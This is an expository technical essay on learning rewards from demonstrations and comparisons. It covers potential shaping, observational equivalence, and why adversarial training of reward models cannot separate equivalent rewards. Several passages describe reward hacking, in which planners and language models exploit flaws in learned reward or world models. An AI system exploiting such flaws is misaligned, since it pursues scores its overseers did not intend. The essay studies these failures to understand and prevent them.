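# Estimation error and observational equivalence: what adversarial training can and cannot fix in a reward model

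## Reward models, planners and the two ways a learned reward can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by maximising a numerical reward. In chess the reward is easy to state: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Nobody knows how to specify the reward for driving a car or answering a question helpfully, so engineers try to learn it from people. A reward model is a function fitted to human or expert data that scores states, actions or outputs, and a planner or policy then searches for behaviour that scores highly. Reward models are already used at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences for Google Maps, learned from 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

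A learned reward can be wrong because the learner saw too little data, or data from the wrong places. It can also be wrong because several rewards predict exactly the same data, in which case more of that data won't help the learner choose between them. Adversarial training, which looks for a reward model's mistakes and corrects them, is a natural response to a shortage of data. Whether it can help when rewards predict the same data is a separate question, and explaining why requires some formal background.

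### The decision problem

Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. At each step the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability that this action leads to each next state s′. The agent then receives a reward R(s, a, s′). Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ². A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected total discounted reward from that state onward.

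The best achievable values satisfy Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The sum is over next states. The quantity inside the maximum, usually written Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. When γ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, so any values that satisfy it are the optimal ones.

An environment with two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", is enough to show most of what matters here. Both actions always work. The discount factor is 0.9, and the reward is 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else.

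The obvious policy is to switch when in A and stay when in B. Under it, B is worth 1 now plus 0.9 times its own value again one step later, so V(B) = 1 + 0.9 V(B), which gives V(B) = 10. From A the agent earns nothing on the first step and then stands in B, so V(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. To check that no other policy does better, work out each action's value when the agent acts optimally afterwards:

| State | Action | Reward now | Next state | Q |
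| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | stay | 0 | A | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| A | switch | 0 | B | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| B | stay | 1 | B | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| B | switch | 0 | A | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

The larger entry in each state belongs to the obvious policy, so Bellman's equation holds and the policy is optimal.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations or comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations: it watches an expert act and asks what reward would make that behaviour sensible. A flawless expert gives away very little. In the two-state environment such an expert switches out of A and stays in B, and would do the same if staying in B paid 100. Many methods therefore assume an entropy-regularised expert, who prefers better actions but takes every action sometimes, with probability

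π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α)

where the sum runs over the available actions and α sets how noisy the choices are. The Q here is a "soft" version, computed with a smoothed maximum that includes a bonus for randomness. At α = 1 the expert in the two-state environment switches out of A about 67 per cent of the time and stays in B about 84 per cent. These frequencies carry information about how much better one action is than another, which the flawless expert's behaviour hides. Economists reached the same formula from a different assumption. In their version, as Rawat and Rust explain, people always choose what is best for them, and the choices look random only because the observer misses part of what they know.

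Comparisons are the other common source. An annotator sees two options and says which is better, which is often much easier than producing a good answer from scratch. The standard statistical model is the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), the probability that the annotator prefers y₁ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

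with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives about 73. The formula works for stretches of behaviour too, with discounted returns in place of rewards. Starting in A, "switch, then stay" returns 0.9 and "stay, then stay" returns 0, so a Bradley–Terry annotator picks the former about 71 per cent of the time.

Engineers fit the reward model by choosing the r that makes the recorded preferences most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. They also describe the usual sequence for language models: fine-tune on human-written answers, fit a reward model to comparisons, then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Without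 the penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

### What a planner does to a reward model

The exploitation is easy to see in a model-based planner, which uses a learned model of the dynamics and a learned reward. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses a typical one. The planner predicts the state after each action in a sequence, up to some horizon, and searches for the sequence with the highest total learned reward. It carries out only the first action, then plans again from the resulting state.

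A high total may mean that the plan is good or that the learned functions overrate it, and a search that uses only the total can't distinguish the two. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect on a planner that draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, draws new ones resembling those, and repeats this 30 times. On a task of steering through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded on 56 per cent of problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30, and 28 per cent when the search was extended to 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The effect varied across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Seven ended up failing between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six at most 8 per cent.

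The mistakes in that experiment were in the learned dynamics. It involved no learned human reward, so it shows what hard search does to an imperfect model but is not direct evidence about reward models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the two problems separately. Reward hacking is possible when the true and learned rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same dynamics. Model exploitation is the same reversal with the reward held fixed and the true dynamics replaced by learned ones. If the planner can choose any policy that gives every action some probability, a learned reward is hackable unless it is indifferent between all policies or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. The hacking can be minor, because the definition counts a reversal between two nearly equal policies as well as a disastrous one. Still, some ranking error is normal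 in a learned reward, and the practical question is which errors more data will remove.

### The adversarial training loop

A planner tends to find plans that the reward model scores too highly. Adversarial reward-model training uses this tendency by repeatedly running the planner's search before deployment, with a person checking the results.

1. Search for inputs on which the current reward model is likely to be wrong.
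2. Have a person, or some stand-in for one, label them.
3. Add the labelled inputs to the data and retrain.
4. Search again, now against the new reward model, and stop when the search no longer finds mistakes.

Reddy and colleagues built a version for control tasks called ReQueST. It uses a learned model of the environment to generate hypothetical trajectories, so users can label unsafe behaviour without anyone having to carry it out. It searches for four kinds of trajectory: those on which several separately trained reward models disagree, those with very high predicted reward, those with very low predicted reward, and those unlike any labelled so far. The high-reward search is the same search a planner performs, and it finds behaviour that the reward model overrates. The user marks each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the program retrains all the reward models on the enlarged data.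 A tuning constant sets the balance between how informative and how realistic the trajectories are, because users can't sensibly label incoherent images.

For language models, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a second language model to find responses that the target reward model scores above a typical answer but another reward model scores low. They pair about a thousand of these responses with ordinary good answers, mark the ordinary answers as better, and train a new reward model from scratch. They stopped after two rounds, when their attack no longer worked. No human labels the pairs. The method assumes that a response is bad if one model scores it high and another scores it very low, whereas the proposal they credit to Amodei and colleagues (2016) had human annotators find the disagreements. This assumption saves a lot of money, but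 whenever it is wrong, the error enters the training data.

Versions of this are current practice. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, set a "Hacker" policy against a frozen reward model while an "Auditor" learns to recognise the Hacker's exploits. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests adversarially trained reward models by training Llama language models against them.

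### The other meaning of "adversarial"

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is different from adversarial training of a reward model, despite the similar name. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) starts with a fixed set of expert demonstrations. A learner acts in the environment, and a classifier, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is higher for steps that look more like the expert's. The learner trains on that reward until the discriminator can't reliably tell the learner's steps from the expert's.

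The contest is between two parts of one fitting procedure. Nobody labels suspect inputs, and the only new data are the learner's own attempts, which provide no new evidence about what the expert wants. The procedure therefore extracts a reward from existing demonstrations, and any ambiguity in those demonstrations remains unless the programmer adds an assumption. Fu and colleagues call inverse reinforcement learning ill-defined, partly because many rewards can explain one optimal policy.

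### Estimation error, support gaps and observational equivalence

Suppose a restaurant always charges £12 for fish and £20 for steak. Someone wants to learn a regular customer's tastes from what he orders.

The customer is a bit fickle, and the observer has seen five dinners, three of them fish. He might choose fish half the time or four times in five. This is estimation error, the part of the error that would vanish with enough well-chosen data of the same kind. Fifty more dinners would give a good enough estimate of how often he chooses fish.

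The kitchen adds lamb on Fridays, but the observer has only come on Tuesdays. However many Tuesdays she records, she won't learn about the lamb until she comes on a Friday. This is a support gap, which is ambiguity about inputs that nobody has queried yet but that the same source of data could reach.

A diner may order fish because he loves it or because he hates spending money. As long as prices stay the same, both motives can predict exactly the same orders, so even a thousand dinners would not tell us which is right. This is called observational equivalence. Changing the prices or asking him might distinguish the motives, but each would be a different source of data.

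Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general definition of observational equivalence. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns what the learner would see with unlimited data, such as the expert's exact probability of each action in each state. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ are observationally equivalent when f(R₁) = f(R₂). The rewards equivalent to the true one form its equivalence class, and a perfect learner with infinite data could end up with any of them. Econometricians have worried about this problem for a century. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, defines the knowable as whatever unlimited amounts of the available type of data would reveal. He notes that the study of identification comes logically before estimation, because if two values of a parameter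 imply the same distribution of data, no estimator can be relied on to converge to the right one.

If two rewards give the same probability to every data set the source can produce, they also give the same probability to every label on every input the adversarial search finds. Retraining on those labels therefore gives no reason to move from one reward to the other.

The difference between a support gap and observational equivalence depends on what one is allowed to ask. In Lewbel's example, an experimenter chooses the temperature of each run, so she can learn what happens at any temperature she can set, but not at a million degrees. A temperature within her range that she hasn't tried is a support gap. Two theories that differ only at a million degrees are observationally equivalent for her. Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem, which is closer to reward learning. A driver must choose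 between letting a train hit several people and diverting it to hit one. A reward that counts lives and a reward that forbids actively harming anyone agree when one track is empty, so labels from such cases can't tell them apart. If the user will answer questions about the rare case where both tracks are occupied, one good query can distinguish the two rewards, but if the only data are recordings of ordinary train journeys in which that case can never arise, the rewards are equivalent.

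Whether a reward is ambiguous therefore depends on the data source. Subtracting 5 from every reward in the two-state environment lowers every value by 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so V(B) becomes −40 and V(A) becomes −41. The gaps between actions don't change, so the expert behaves the same way and demonstrations can't reveal the shift. Bradley–Terry comparisons between stretches of equal length can't reveal it either, because both returns fall by the same amount. Comparisons between a one-step and a two-step stretch can, because the longer stretch loses 9.5 and the shorter only 5. A single numerical reward from a user also reveals the shift if the scale has a fixed zero.

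Skalse and colleagues consider the ambiguity harmless if every reward in the equivalence class leads to the same result in the intended application. The shifted reward meets this condition in the original environment, where it leads to the same policy as the true reward. Suppose the environment also has an exit that ends the episode, with no reward afterwards. Under the true reward, the agent should still go to B and stay there. Under the shifted reward, each further step brings a reward of −4 or lower, so the planner takes the exit immediately.

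A uniform shift is the mildest case of potential shaping, a much larger family of changes to the reward that can't be detected from demonstrations in one environment. Rawat and Rust note that rewards differing in this way can lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change.

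## Proofs of what one fixed environment leaves undetermined

### Potential shaping

Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and change the reward of every step to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies whatever the dynamics. The reason is a cancellation. On entering s′ the agent gains γΦ(s′), and on the next step it pays Φ(s′), which the discount turns into γΦ(s′). Over n steps from s₀ to sₙ only the two ends survive, so the discounted return G becomes

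G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As n grows, γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to zero, so the return of every infinite trajectory from s₀ falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀). Q(s, a) and V(s) therefore both fall by Φ(s), and the differences in Q between actions in the same state don't change. Skalse and colleagues prove that the soft Q of an entropy-regularised expert also falls by Φ(s). Adding the same constant to the value of every action in a state doesn't change the softmax, so this expert's choice frequencies don't change either.

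In the two-state environment, where staying in B pays 1 and everything else pays 0, set Φ(A) = 0 and try two values for Φ(B):

| State | Action | True reward | Shaped, Φ(B) = 10 | Shaped, Φ(B) = −10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | switch | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| B | stay | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | switch | 0 | −10 | 10 |

With Φ(B) = 10, the agent gets a reward of 9 for moving to B and 0 for staying there. With Φ(B) = −10, the step with the highest reward is leaving B. Yet the optimal policy is the same in all three columns. For Φ(B) = 10, the Q-values in A are 8.1 for staying and 9 for switching, and in B they are 0 for staying and −1.9 for switching. The gaps between the two actions, 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B, are the same as under the true reward.

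The uniform shift of −5 from the previous section is the case Φ = 50 everywhere, since 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5. It went wrong when the environment had an exit because it left out the penalty that proper shaping applies there. Proper shaping requires a potential of zero in any state that ends the episode, so with Φ = 50 elsewhere, taking the exit would carry a penalty of 50, and the agent would correctly stay in B, which is worth −40.

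### One reward for every value function

Shaping shows that many rewards fit an expert's behaviour, but not whether it accounts for all of them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answered this for entropy-regularised experts. They write the reward as a table r(s, a), with one number for each state and action. In their Theorem 1, the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor, the noise level α and the expert's exact policy π, which gives every action some probability. Then for any function v of states whatsoever, there is exactly one reward table under which π is the expert's policy and v is its value function:

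r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Half of the proof shows that every reward table that produces the expert's policy must fit the formula. For a softmax expert, α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Solving for the reward gives the formula with V in place of v.

The other half is to show that an arbitrary v really does come out as the value function. Suppose that the true value under this reward were V, and let g = (V − v)/α. Substituting the formula into the equation for soft values gives

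exp g(s) = Σ π(a | s) exp( γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) g(s′) )

where the outer sum is over actions and the inner one over next states. The right-hand side is an average of terms that all lie between exp(γ · min g) and exp(γ · max g). At the state where g is smallest, this gives min g ≥ γ · min g, which is impossible for a negative number when γ is below 1. At the state where g is largest, it gives max g ≤ γ · max g, which is impossible for a positive one. So g is zero everywhere and V = v.

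Cao and colleagues also count the free numbers. With |S| states and |A| actions, the table has |S| × |A| entries. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers. That leaves |S| free numbers, the values v(s).

The two-state environment has four rewards to learn and only two frequencies to learn them from, 67 per cent for switching out of A and 84 per cent for staying in B. Choosing v = 0 everywhere makes each reward the logarithm of the action's probability, which gives −1.09 for staying in A, −0.41 for switching out, −0.17 for staying in B and −1.86 for leaving it. These rewards describe an expert who cares only about the current step but behaves exactly like the one who is planning ahead for the reward in B. Cao and colleagues remark that many methods based on maximum entropy tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator.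 The two experts can't be told apart because Q combines the immediate reward with a preference over future states, and behaviour in one environment reveals only the combination.

### What each kind of data leaves open

A shaped reward fits an expert's policy in fixed dynamics as well as the true reward does. This claim is often extended to all data, but for comparisons it depends on what the annotator compares, and in one important case it is false. Skalse and colleagues derived the equivalence class of rewards for many data sources, always assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it.

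A trajectory begins in a starting state and continues forever, while a fragment is a finite stretch that may begin in any state. Next-state redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible next states while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, adding 7 to the reward for one and subtracting 7 from the other leaves the expected reward unchanged. Redistribution also allows any reward on transitions that the dynamics rule out.

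| Data source | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
| --- | --- |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps those actions, and only those, optimal |
| Softmax choices in every state | Potential shaping and next-state redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; any change to transitions that the agent can never reach |
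| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Changes to impossible transitions only |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive rescaling and changes to impossible transitions; in some environments much more |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the changes that noisy ones allow, and positive rescaling |

**Optimal policies.** Any value function can be used to build a reward that fits a flawless expert, by letting the optimal actions attain it exactly and every other action fall short by any amount. In the two-state environment, the reward could be 0 for the two optimal actions, −1 for staying in A and −1,000 for leaving B. Even more rewards fit if the expert shows only some of the optimal actions, because a reward of zero everywhere then fits any behaviour. The learner gets less information from recorded trajectories than from the full policy, since a flawless expert may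 never visit some states.

The noise in a softmax policy removes most of this freedom, because the action probabilities depend on the size of the gaps between Q-values. Only shaping and redistribution remain. Shaping shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, and redistribution leaves them unchanged. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is no longer possible and the result agrees with Cao and colleagues' theorem. The overall scale of the reward is known only because the noise level α is known, since doubling both the rewards and α gives the same policy.

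Bradley–Terry choices between whole trajectories depend only on differences in return, so comparing every trajectory with one reference trajectory determines all the returns up to a single constant. Shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from each return, which the comparisons can't detect if every episode starts with the same potential. When all episodes start in A, no number of comparisons can rule out either shaped column of the table above. If some start in B, the potential must be equal in the two states, and only the uniform shift remains possible.

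**Fragments.** The common claim fails here. When the annotator compares one step of staying in B with one step of switching out of A, the true rewards are 1 and 0, so she picks staying about 73 per cent of the time. Under the shaped reward with Φ(B) = 10, the rewards are 0 and 9, and she would pick staying about once in 8,000 comparisons. A few answers are therefore enough to reject the shaped reward.

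The proof by Skalse and colleagues uses a fragment of length zero, which has a return of 0 under any reward. If β is the known precision of the annotator's choices (1 in the plain Bradley–Terry formula) and P the probability that she prefers a single transition to this empty fragment, then

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log( P / (1 − P) )

Comparing a step with nothing may confuse an annotator, but comparing one-step and two-step fragments also works. If two rewards give the same odds in every comparison, their returns must differ by the same constant c on every fragment. The difference is c on one step and c + γc on two steps. These must be equal, so c is zero. The comparisons therefore leave no ambiguity from shaping, shift or scale.

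Which fragments the annotator sees matters a great deal. "Stay, then switch" and "switch, then stay" both take two steps from A to B. Their true returns are 0 and 0.9, and their returns under Φ(B) = 10 are 8.1 and 9. The difference is 0.9 either way, because the two ends cancel. A data set made only of such pairs says nothing about the potential, however many it contains. (Comparisons of answers to the same prompt, as used for language models, likewise leave a constant for each prompt.)

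**Noiseless comparisons.** A perfect annotator is less informative than one who makes mistakes at a known rate. She always prefers a reward of 1 to a reward of 0, and would do the same if the 1 were 100, so her choice doesn't show how large the difference is. Comparing longer fragments sometimes does. Skalse and colleagues give an environment with one state and two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. Taking the better action once is exactly as good as taking the other twice, so the annotator is indifferent between them, and this indifference fixes the ratio of the two rewards.

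In other environments the annotator reveals only a ranking, which may not be enough to choose well. Suppose an episode lasts one step, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The annotator ranks the outcomes 3, 1, 0. She would give the same ranking if the reward of 3 were 1.5 instead, but that change would lower the risky action's average reward from 1.5 to 0.75, making the safe action better.

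The strong result for noisy comparisons of fragments holds only if each comparison is repeated often enough to learn its exact probability and the noise follows the assumed formula. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the rewards. The theorem therefore shows that shaping can sometimes be detected, but not that real annotators' comparisons will reveal it.

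### Why adversarial queries do not help

More data of the same kind can't separate equivalent rewards, and neither can a search that adapts to each answer. The proof for the search is a few lines long.

Let R₁ and R₂ be observationally equivalent under some data source. A query q is anything one may ask of that source, such as putting the expert in a chosen state or showing an annotator a chosen pair, and y is the answer. Equivalence means that P(y | q, R₁) = P(y | q, R₂) for every allowed query and every answer. Now let a search procedure choose each query in any way it likes from the record so far. The probability of a complete record under a reward R is

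P(record | R) = Π P(qₜ | earlier record) × P(yₜ | qₜ, R)

with the product running over all the rounds. The search procedure doesn't know the true reward, so the first factor is the same under R₁ and R₂. This holds even for a search directed by the current reward model, because the model was itself computed from earlier answers. The second factor is the same by equivalence. The likelihood ratio between the two rewards is therefore 1 in every round and 1 for the whole record.

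A Bayesian who thought R₁ twice as likely as R₂ before the first query will still think so after the millionth. Any rule for guessing between the two rewards produces the same guesses with the same probabilities whichever is true. Its chance of being right when R₁ is true and its chance of being right when R₂ is true therefore add up to at most 1, a total that a rule ignoring the data can also reach.

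Suppose that an adversarial training loop uses data from a softmax expert in the two-state environment, and the reward model has settled on the column with Φ(B) = 10. The search can place the expert in A or B any number of times. The model correctly predicts that the expert switches 67 per cent of the time in A, and its predictions for B are also correct. The search finds no disagreement beyond sampling noise, so the stopping rule applies and the loop ends with a reward that is wrong by 9 on one entry and by 10 on another.

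A search based on disagreement between several reward models can fail differently, because separately trained models may learn different potentials. If the search measures disagreement in predicted answers, it stops, as before. If it measures disagreement in raw rewards, it will keep finding large disagreements and requesting labels that can't resolve them.

The loop can still help with such a data source. Until the reward model reaches the equivalence class, some of its predictions are wrong, and a search may find them much faster than random sampling would. The proof is about what happens once the model has reached that class.

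The proof also has two easily overlooked conditions. The queries must come from the original data source, so the proof doesn't cover changing the dynamics or asking a new kind of question. Whoever picks the queries must also not know the true reward, because if the annotator chose them herself, her choice would be evidence about what she wants. Skalse and colleagues exclude a similar loophole for experts, who could in principle encode the entire reward in the decimal places of a probability.

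### When the ambiguity does no harm

A learner can rank every policy correctly without identifying the true reward exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ by potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive rescaling. Demonstrations from a softmax expert leave only shaping and redistribution undetermined. A learner with unlimited data from an expert that is truly softmax therefore gets the whole ranking right, as long as the planner uses the same dynamics and discount factor. In the terms of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a reward learned this way can't be hacked in that environment.

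Demonstrations by a flawless expert give a weaker guarantee, because they determine which policies are best but almost never how the others rank. That ranking matters because training in practice often doesn't reach an optimal policy.

Suppose the learned reward is −1 for staying in A, −1,000 for leaving B and 0 otherwise, and training can produce only an agent that goes to B but then slips back to A on one step in ten. Starting from A, that agent's true value is about 7.4, while idling in A is worth 0. Under the learned reward, the slips lower the agent's value to about −826, and idling is worth −10. Anyone choosing between the two agents by the learned reward would pick the idle one, even though that reward has the same optimal policy as the true reward.

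### New dynamics

People often want a reward so that they can use it in a different environment, because a reward is supposed to stay the same when circumstances change. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique, which argued that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a model fitted to their old behaviour may fail to predict their new behaviour.

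Shaping looks harmless in this respect too, since Ng, Harada and Russell's result covers all dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove the stronger result that two rewards rank all probability distributions over trajectories from a given state the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping and positive rescaling. Changing the dynamics only affects which of these distributions the agent can bring about, so a shaped reward remains safe.

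But this is true only if the model stores the shaping on full transitions, as a function of s, a and s′. Many reward models score only the state and action. In that case, Cao and colleagues' formula shows that the table contains the term γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′), which depends on the old dynamics.

Suppose the two actions in A swap effects, so that "stay" now leads to B and "switch" leaves the agent in A. The right policy is to choose "stay" in A and then remain in B, which has a true return of 9 from A. But the column with Φ(B) = 10 still gives a reward of 9 for (A, switch), so a planner using it chooses "switch" in A forever. It predicts a reward of 9 at every step and a discounted return of 90, while the true return is 0. The planner also leaves B if it starts there, because leaving gives a reward of −10 and then a return of 90 from the next step, for a total of −10 + 0.9 × 90 = 71.

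If the model had stored the same shaping on transitions, the 9 would be attached to the move from A to B, whichever action caused it. Staying in A would yield 0, and the planner would correctly go to B.

The transition version can still fail. Before the swap, "switch" never kept the agent in A, so no demonstration depended on the reward for that transition. The shaping formula assigns it a reward of 0, but a learned model could assign it 50 and fit the data just as well. The learned reward is safe under new dynamics only if it differs from the true reward by shaping alone on every transition, including those that were impossible during training.

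Skalse and colleagues show in their Theorem 4.2 that a learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong wherever the dynamics change. For any true reward, training dynamics, new dynamics, and table of numbers L(s, a), there is a reward that differs from the true one only by next-state redistribution under the training dynamics, and whose expected value under the new dynamics is L(s, a) for every state and action where the two dynamics differ. If the dynamics change everywhere, the learned reward's expected value could be anything for every state and action.

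The proof treats each state and action separately, with the rewards for each next state as the unknowns. One equation sets their average under the old probabilities to the true expected reward, and another sets their average under the new probabilities to L(s, a). Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the two equations always have a solution.

Suppose a robot's step succeeds 90 per cent of the time in training and 80 per cent of the time in deployment, and the true reward is 0 whether it succeeds or slips. Let the learned reward be −100 for success and 900 for a slip. In training, the average learned reward is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 900 = 0, which matches the true reward. In deployment it is 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 900 = 100, so the planner will seek out this step even though its true reward is still 0.

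Skalse and Abate prove that, in the worst case, the problem does not shrink as the two environments become more alike. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising one in place of the other. If the dynamics differ in even one state, every equivalence class has a diameter of 1, the maximum, under the new dynamics.

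The smaller the change in the environment, the stranger the rewards needed to produce a large error. If the success rate falls only from 90 to 89 per cent, raising a true average of 0 to 100 takes rewards of −1,000 and 9,000. If the learner allows no reward larger than 1 in size, the same change can raise a true average of 0 to at most about 0.011. Skalse and Abate point out that guarantees may return if the true reward is probably simple and the learner looks for simple rewards. That seems a reasonable defence against absurd rewards for slipping, but the assumption would be ruling out rewards that the data couldn't, and the data source offers no way to check it.

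If the true reward depends only on states and actions, redistribution is impossible and this theorem no longer applies. The failure with the swapped actions can still occur, because it came from shaping a reward table of that same form. More varied data can help with both problems if the environments differ enough.

### A different discount factor or a short horizon

Storing the shaping on transitions protects against new dynamics only while the planner keeps the discount factor γ that the shaping was built with. If the planner uses another one, γ′, the shaped reward splits into two parts:

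R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ R + γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is proper shaping for γ′ and does not affect the policy. The remainder is an ordinary reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) for arriving in s′, and this reward is arbitrary because Φ was arbitrary.

In the column with Φ(B) = −10, a planner with a discount factor of 0.5 faces a hidden penalty of 0.4 × 10 = 4 for each arrival in B, which outweighs the true reward of 1 for staying. The planner leaves B at once, collects 10, and then remains in A. Under the true reward it should have stayed in B, because staying is worth 2 at this discount factor and leaving is worth at most 0.5.

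A planner with a discount factor of 0.85 would still behave correctly with this potential, since the penalty is only 0.5. But with another potential in the class, Φ(B) = −c, the planner leaves B whenever its discount factor is below 0.9 − 1/c, so c = 100 misleads even a planner that uses 0.88. Large positive potentials mislead planners with discount factors above 0.9.

Skalse and Abate proved the general result that a data source that can't detect shaping at one discount factor can't guarantee the right optimal policy at any other. The equivalence class again has a diameter of 1, however close the two factors are. The only exception is an environment in which the agent's action never affects which state comes next. They also show that if a learner can't detect shaping and guesses the expert's discount factor wrongly, it has no guarantee of the right optimal policy at any discount factor.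 The guess is likely to be wrong, because they cite a large body of evidence that people don't discount exponentially.

A planner can have the right discount factor and still go wrong by not looking far enough ahead. By the formula for fragments, a planner with a horizon of H steps maximises

G + γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

All the planner's plans begin in the same state, so Φ(s₀) doesn't affect which one it chooses. The leftover term γᴴΦ(s_H) does, because it adds a bonus for finishing in a state with high potential. With H = 1 and Φ(B) = −10, the planner in B calculates a reward of 2 for staying and 10 for leaving, so it leaves.

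At longer horizons, the planner's behavior depends on whether it commits to its plan. With H = 2, its best plan from B is to stay and then switch, so that it doesn't finish in B. It leaves if it carries out both steps, but if it replans after the first, as the planner in Reddy and colleagues' experiments does, it keeps postponing its departure and behaves perfectly. From A, the planner needs a horizon of at least 3 for moving to B to clearly look worthwhile.

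The agent can only be lucky in this way if it can put off the move, and in an environment with irreversible moves it may have to commit early. A horizon H is safe if γᴴ times the spread between the highest and lowest potentials is smaller than the true difference between the plans. With γ = 0.9, a spread of 1,000 and a true difference of 1, H must be at least 66 steps. Since the data place no limit on the spread, no fixed horizon is safe for the whole equivalence class.

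The planner can remove the leftover term by adding γᴴV′(s_H), the discounted value of the final state, to each plan's return. It must compute V′ using the same shaped reward, the original discount factor, and the dynamics it is planning for. Then V′(s_H) = V(s_H) − Φ(s_H), so the potential cancels and the planner ranks its plans exactly as it would with the true reward and values.

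## Proofs of which added data shrink the equivalence class

A shaped reward that fits one expert perfectly can mislead a planner with another discount factor. For the same reason, demonstrations from an expert with another discount factor can help the learner reject the shaped reward. In the two-state environment, the shaped reward with Φ(B) = 10 fits the original expert, whose discount factor is 0.9, as well as the true reward does. But an entropy-regularised expert with a discount factor of 0.5 would switch out of A 59 per cent of the time under the true reward and 99 per cent under the shaped one. A dozen of this expert's visits to A would almost always be enough to reject the shaped reward.

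One expert's behaviour isn't enough to separate the immediate reward from the value of what follows. A second expert with the same reward but less patience gives the future less weight. If the second expert instead has the same reward but acts under different dynamics, her actions lead to different futures. In the extreme case, an expert whose discount factor is zero, or whose actions never affect the next state, chooses by immediate reward alone.

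### The equations for two experts

Cao and colleagues' formula turns an expert's policy and value function into a reward. If two experts share a reward, the formula must give the same number for both, in every state s and for every action a:

α log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = α log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

The observer knows everything here except the value functions v₁ and v₂, so there are |S| × |A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions w₁ and w₂ that satisfy the same equations without the logarithms:

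w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′)

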